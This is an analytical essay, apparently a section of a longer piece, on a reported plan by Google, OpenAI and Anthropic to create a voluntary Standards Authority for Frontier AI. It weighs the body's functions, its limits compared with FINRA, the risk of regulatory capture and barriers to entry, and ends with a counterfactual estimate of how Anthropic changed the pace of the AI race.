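Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning to write common safety rules themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI had confirmed the talks. Claims Journal reports that the talks had been under way for several weeks, so Amodei's essay of 12 September didn't start them. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Hassabis had proposed an American standards body in July, so Google DeepMind seems to have led publicly on this.

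Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly setting up an AI safety organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define what companies must do to keep their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its organisers hadn't decided whether it should test models itself, since a centre in the Commerce Department already does some testing.

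Supporters can argue that SAFA would raise the minimum safety standard. If every member has to report an incident within the same number of days, a company can't gain an advantage by keeping quiet. Common rules could also solve the problem in the race model, where each team would take more care if it knew that the others would too. The companies must still comply with competition law. OpenAI told reporters that it didn't need an exemption to cooperate on safety, while Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would require government support.

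The organisers took the idea from FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. But brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. SAFA would at first be voluntary and have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A developer that disliked a rule could leave, and the companies that most need higher minimum standards might never join. Zuckerberg rejects common standards, and the organisers don't expect SAFA's first assessments to include Meta or most open-weight developers.

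Critics suspect that SAFA would help the companies avoid government regulation. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, points out that the three companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a joint public and private regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected publicly. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The companies therefore probably didn't create SAFA just to avoid regulation, but it could still have that effect if legislators decide that the problem is already being handled.

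Some people in the industry also fear that SAFA would make it harder for new competitors to enter, particularly developers of open models. Its effects would depend heavily on who votes on the rules. If the three founders had to agree unanimously and their filters blocked 99%, 95% and 80% of dangerous requests, they might set the standard at 80%. That would improve safety if an outside company that blocked only 50% joined, but it would also give the company that blocked 99% an excuse to do less.

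### What would have happened without Anthropic

The dates show who acted first, but they can't establish cause, because nobody can observe an industry in which Anthropic's founders stayed at OpenAI. The usual arguments on both sides also claim too much, because most of the changes would probably have happened eventually. Anthropic deserves credit or blame only for how much it hastened or altered them.

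If OpenAI would have added its filters against biological weapons in January 2026 anyway, Anthropic's example gave the public six extra months of protection. Competition with Anthropic took away four months of preparation if OpenAI would otherwise have released ChatGPT in March 2023. On the earlier assumption that each year of preparation removes one percentage point of catastrophic risk, losing those four months would add a third of a point. The filters' benefit might be larger or much smaller than this harm, depending on how many dangerous requests they stopped and how long the early start in 2022 continued to affect the race.

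Outsiders can learn more from Anthropic's delay to its next model, because they know when it was announced and can watch how rivals respond. If OpenAI or Google postpones comparable training by January and says Anthropic's delay made this possible, that will be good evidence of a race to the top. If either speeds up to take advantage, that will be evidence that one developer's restraint helps another get ahead. Most past decisions are harder for outsiders to explain, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal internal messages about why the company released its models when it did.
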